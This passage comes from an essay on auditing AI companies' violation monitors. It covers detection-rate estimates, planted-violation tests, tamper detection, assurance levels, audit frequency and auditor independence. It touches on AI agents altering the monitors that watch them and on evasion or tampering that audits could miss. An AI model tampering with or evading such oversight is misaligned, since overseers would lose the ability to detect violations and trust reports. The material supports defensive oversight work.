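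A separate source of confirmed violations makes it possible to estimate the monitor's detection rate from real cases. Suppose the monitor flagged 21 real cases of unapproved access last year. If it catches 84% of cases, as the planted test implied, there were about 25 in total. But the network security team, working from its own traffic records, confirmed 12 cases, and the monitor had flagged only six of them. That suggests a detection rate of 50% and a total of about 42. The monitor and the security team together have already found 27 different cases, more than the estimated total of 25.

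Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. The method assumes that the two sources find cases independently. In practice, blatant violations are likely to show up in both, which makes the monitor look better than it is. Twelve cases also give only a rough estimate, with a range of about 25% to 75%. Still, the company should doubt its 84% until it can explain the difference.

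Separate records can also reveal activities that the monitor did not record. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, or tracking how a company uses its computing power, partly to find large undisclosed training runs. If the company's chips were busy for 100,000 hours and its list of projects covers only 80,000, an auditor should ask what happened in the other 20,000. This tracking is technically difficult, and at lower levels of scrutiny auditors would have to take the company's word for much of it.

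### Checking every change to the monitor

A test result applies to the monitor as it was when tested. The result can become obsolete if the monitor's thresholds, exclusions or input data change, or if different people start receiving its alarms.

Replaying old records is an easy way to check such a change. Suppose the current rules flagged 120 events last month and the proposed rules flag 95 when run on the same records. Comparing the individual events might show that 31 have disappeared and six are new, while the totals alone would suggest only a modest reduction in noise. A person can read all 37 in a day or so and find out whether any of the 31 was a real violation. The company should then run the planted set again, because last month's records may contain no example of a violation that the new rules miss.

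This works only for changes that somebody declares. To find undeclared changes, a separate system can compute a fingerprint of the running rules every hour and compare it with the approved version's. The monitor can also send this system a regular signal, and the system can raise an alarm if a signal doesn't arrive. Neither the monitor's operators nor the company's AI agents should be able to change this second system. An agent can still propose an improvement to the monitor, but its account should not have permission to install one, and somebody outside the team that wants the change should approve it.

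### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders can do only as much of this testing as their access allows. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, the ability to turn filters off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; differences between documents and practice |
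| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, safety documents, past incidents, and interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model, training data, continuous monitoring, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
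| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommended that every frontier developer start with AAL-1 and that the leading ones soon move up to AAL-2. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, which lasts six weeks but includes transcripts from earlier tests, seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

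The levels are useful because they make an auditor state what a conclusion rests on. "We found no undisclosed training runs" means little at AAL-1, where the auditor largely accepts the company's account of what it has trained. But the levels don't remove the regress problem. An AAL-3 auditor relies heavily on continuous monitoring and assumes it works as intended, so a fault in the monitor could mislead the auditor for years. AAL-4 is the only level at which specialists attack the verification tools and teams that share no tools or suppliers check the same claims.

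A company can test that assumption without waiting for AAL-4 by planting 50 violations, which requires no new hardware and little access beyond what an AAL-2 auditor already has. The test can reveal a monitor that doesn't work, though it won't expose an elaborate deception by senior management.

### How often to check

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. Safety culture and governance change slowly, so an assessment once or twice a year may be enough. Training runs, releases and incidents should each prompt a review. A model's behaviour and settings can change at any time, so software should monitor them continuously. Auditors should list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and the conclusion should lapse or drop to a lower status when one of them changes materially.

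Nobody has settled which changes are material. Accountants can start from a sum of money, such as an error worth 5% of profit, but AI has no common unit for comparing a new tool with a looser filter. Giving a chatbot access to email may take one line of configuration and create more danger than a month of more training. Counting only new models as material would leave the email access unexamined, but if every change suspended the audit's conclusions, a company that makes 200 changes a month would never have a valid audit.

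A workable compromise is to agree in advance on a list of changes that always trigger a review, which could include new models, new tools and weaker filters. Changes to the wording of the user interface would only be logged. For everything in between, software could rerun the standard tests and call an auditor if the results moved by more than an agreed amount. The software should compare the results with those of the last version that people fully assessed, not just the previous one. Each quarter, the auditor should also examine some changes that the company classed as minor. If one of them altered the model's behaviour, the list of triggers needs to be longer.

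A fault in the monitor that begins at a random time between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, which is about six months with an annual test and half an hour with an hourly one. Tests that take little effort should therefore run constantly, and those that take more should be reserved for after something has changed or for faults that develop slowly.

| When | What to test |
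|---|---|
| Continuously | Whether the monitor is running, has examined every record and uses the approved rules; whether it flags a simple planted violation every hour |
| After a new model, tool or filter | Whether the monitor still recognises violations, using fresh human labels and a new planted set |
| After any change to the monitor | Which old events it now treats differently, and whether it still catches the planted set |
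| After somebody else finds a violation | Why the monitor missed it, and whether it missed others like it |
| Every year | New kinds of planted violation, a sample of passed events, the list of material changes, and private interviews about pressure to weaken checks |

The company could spread its 50 planted violations over the year, at about one a week, to find a serious fault sooner. But the annual figure would then mix results from different versions of the monitor. If the monitor changed substantially in July, the company should report the two halves of the year separately, even though each will have a wider interval.

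### Who should do the testing

Internal auditors can do most of the frequent testing. They already have the standing access that Minkkinen and colleagues thought continuous auditing requires, and they know about old servers that others forget. But their employer decides their pay and careers, and Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent to provide credible assurance on its own. An internal audit team can tell the board that the monitor missed eight planted violations, but outsiders can't know whether it would publish the same result just before a major release.

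An outside auditor is better placed to choose the annual planted violations, keep the sealed list and report the score, but usually depends on the company's fees. A contract can make payment independent of the result, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into payment models that avoid this dependence. In the meantime, they recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers, and that audit firms avoid relying heavily on one client.

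The last of these is hard to achieve in such a small industry. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the Accord's six signatories and charged them equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take other kinds of client. The second option seems better, since a higher limit would leave the auditor just as dependent.

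Regulators don't depend on developers for repeat business, and they can have the legal power to demand records a company would rather withhold. But few have enough specialists to test every monitor at every developer. They could instead check a sample of audits, for instance by repeating five of the 50 planted violations. If the monitor misses three that the auditor reported as caught, the regulator has reason to doubt both the audit and the monitor.

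Brundage and colleagues propose creating a body to do this, which they call an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the proposal, and they would be among the first people the new body inspected. Their organisations could also gain business if audits became more common, so they have a financial interest in supporting the proposal.

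### The dispute over rules for auditors

The White House Accord requires its signatories to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. In November 2026, two people who do this work argued that the accord needs rules for auditors and evaluators too. Desai pointed out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One auditor might spend months examining every important control, while another, who had helped design the controls, might accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai called for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work.

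Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case, adding that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. The article is open about this commercial interest. Desai's company, Schellman, also sells accredited AI assurance. Both would probably benefit from rules requiring accreditation, because established audit firms could get accredited sooner than a new research group.

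Their interest is a reason to examine the proposed rules closely, but the gap they describe is real. The Chinese cities that hired the operators of their own pollution monitors for other work show what can happen when an independence rule is too narrow. Requiring auditors to disclose conflicts and banning them from auditing their own designs would place almost no burden on an honest newcomer. Accreditation is more debatable. An accounting firm may know how to test whether a control worked all year but not how to uncover a model's hidden abilities, while a nonprofit evaluator may have the opposite strengths. Desai accepts that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Strict entry requirements written today could exclude people the work needs and lock in immature methods.

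AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluating frontier AI, already covers financial conflicts and bars payment that depends on the result, according to Brundage and colleagues. The government could refer to it instead of writing rules from scratch, but AEF-1 is designed for evaluating models and would need additions to cover tests of a company's monitoring.

The White House statement of 3 December, which set the deadline for hiring auditors, came closest to a government response. The terms Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post include no qualifications for the auditors and don't address the November criticisms. The task force behind the statement could take up the question later. Its chair, Jay Clayton, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board that inspects American financial auditors. Among the companies, Anthropic has acknowledged that the field has no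 agreed standards for evaluators' access or reporting. This acknowledgment supports part of the critics' argument but doesn't extend to their remedy.

For the contracts due by 31 December, the companies and their auditors will therefore have to write most of the rules themselves. To find out whether an auditor will test the monitoring or only describe it, a board member can check if the contract lets the auditor plant violations without warning the staff, read the monitor's raw records, and publish the number of violations the monitor missed.
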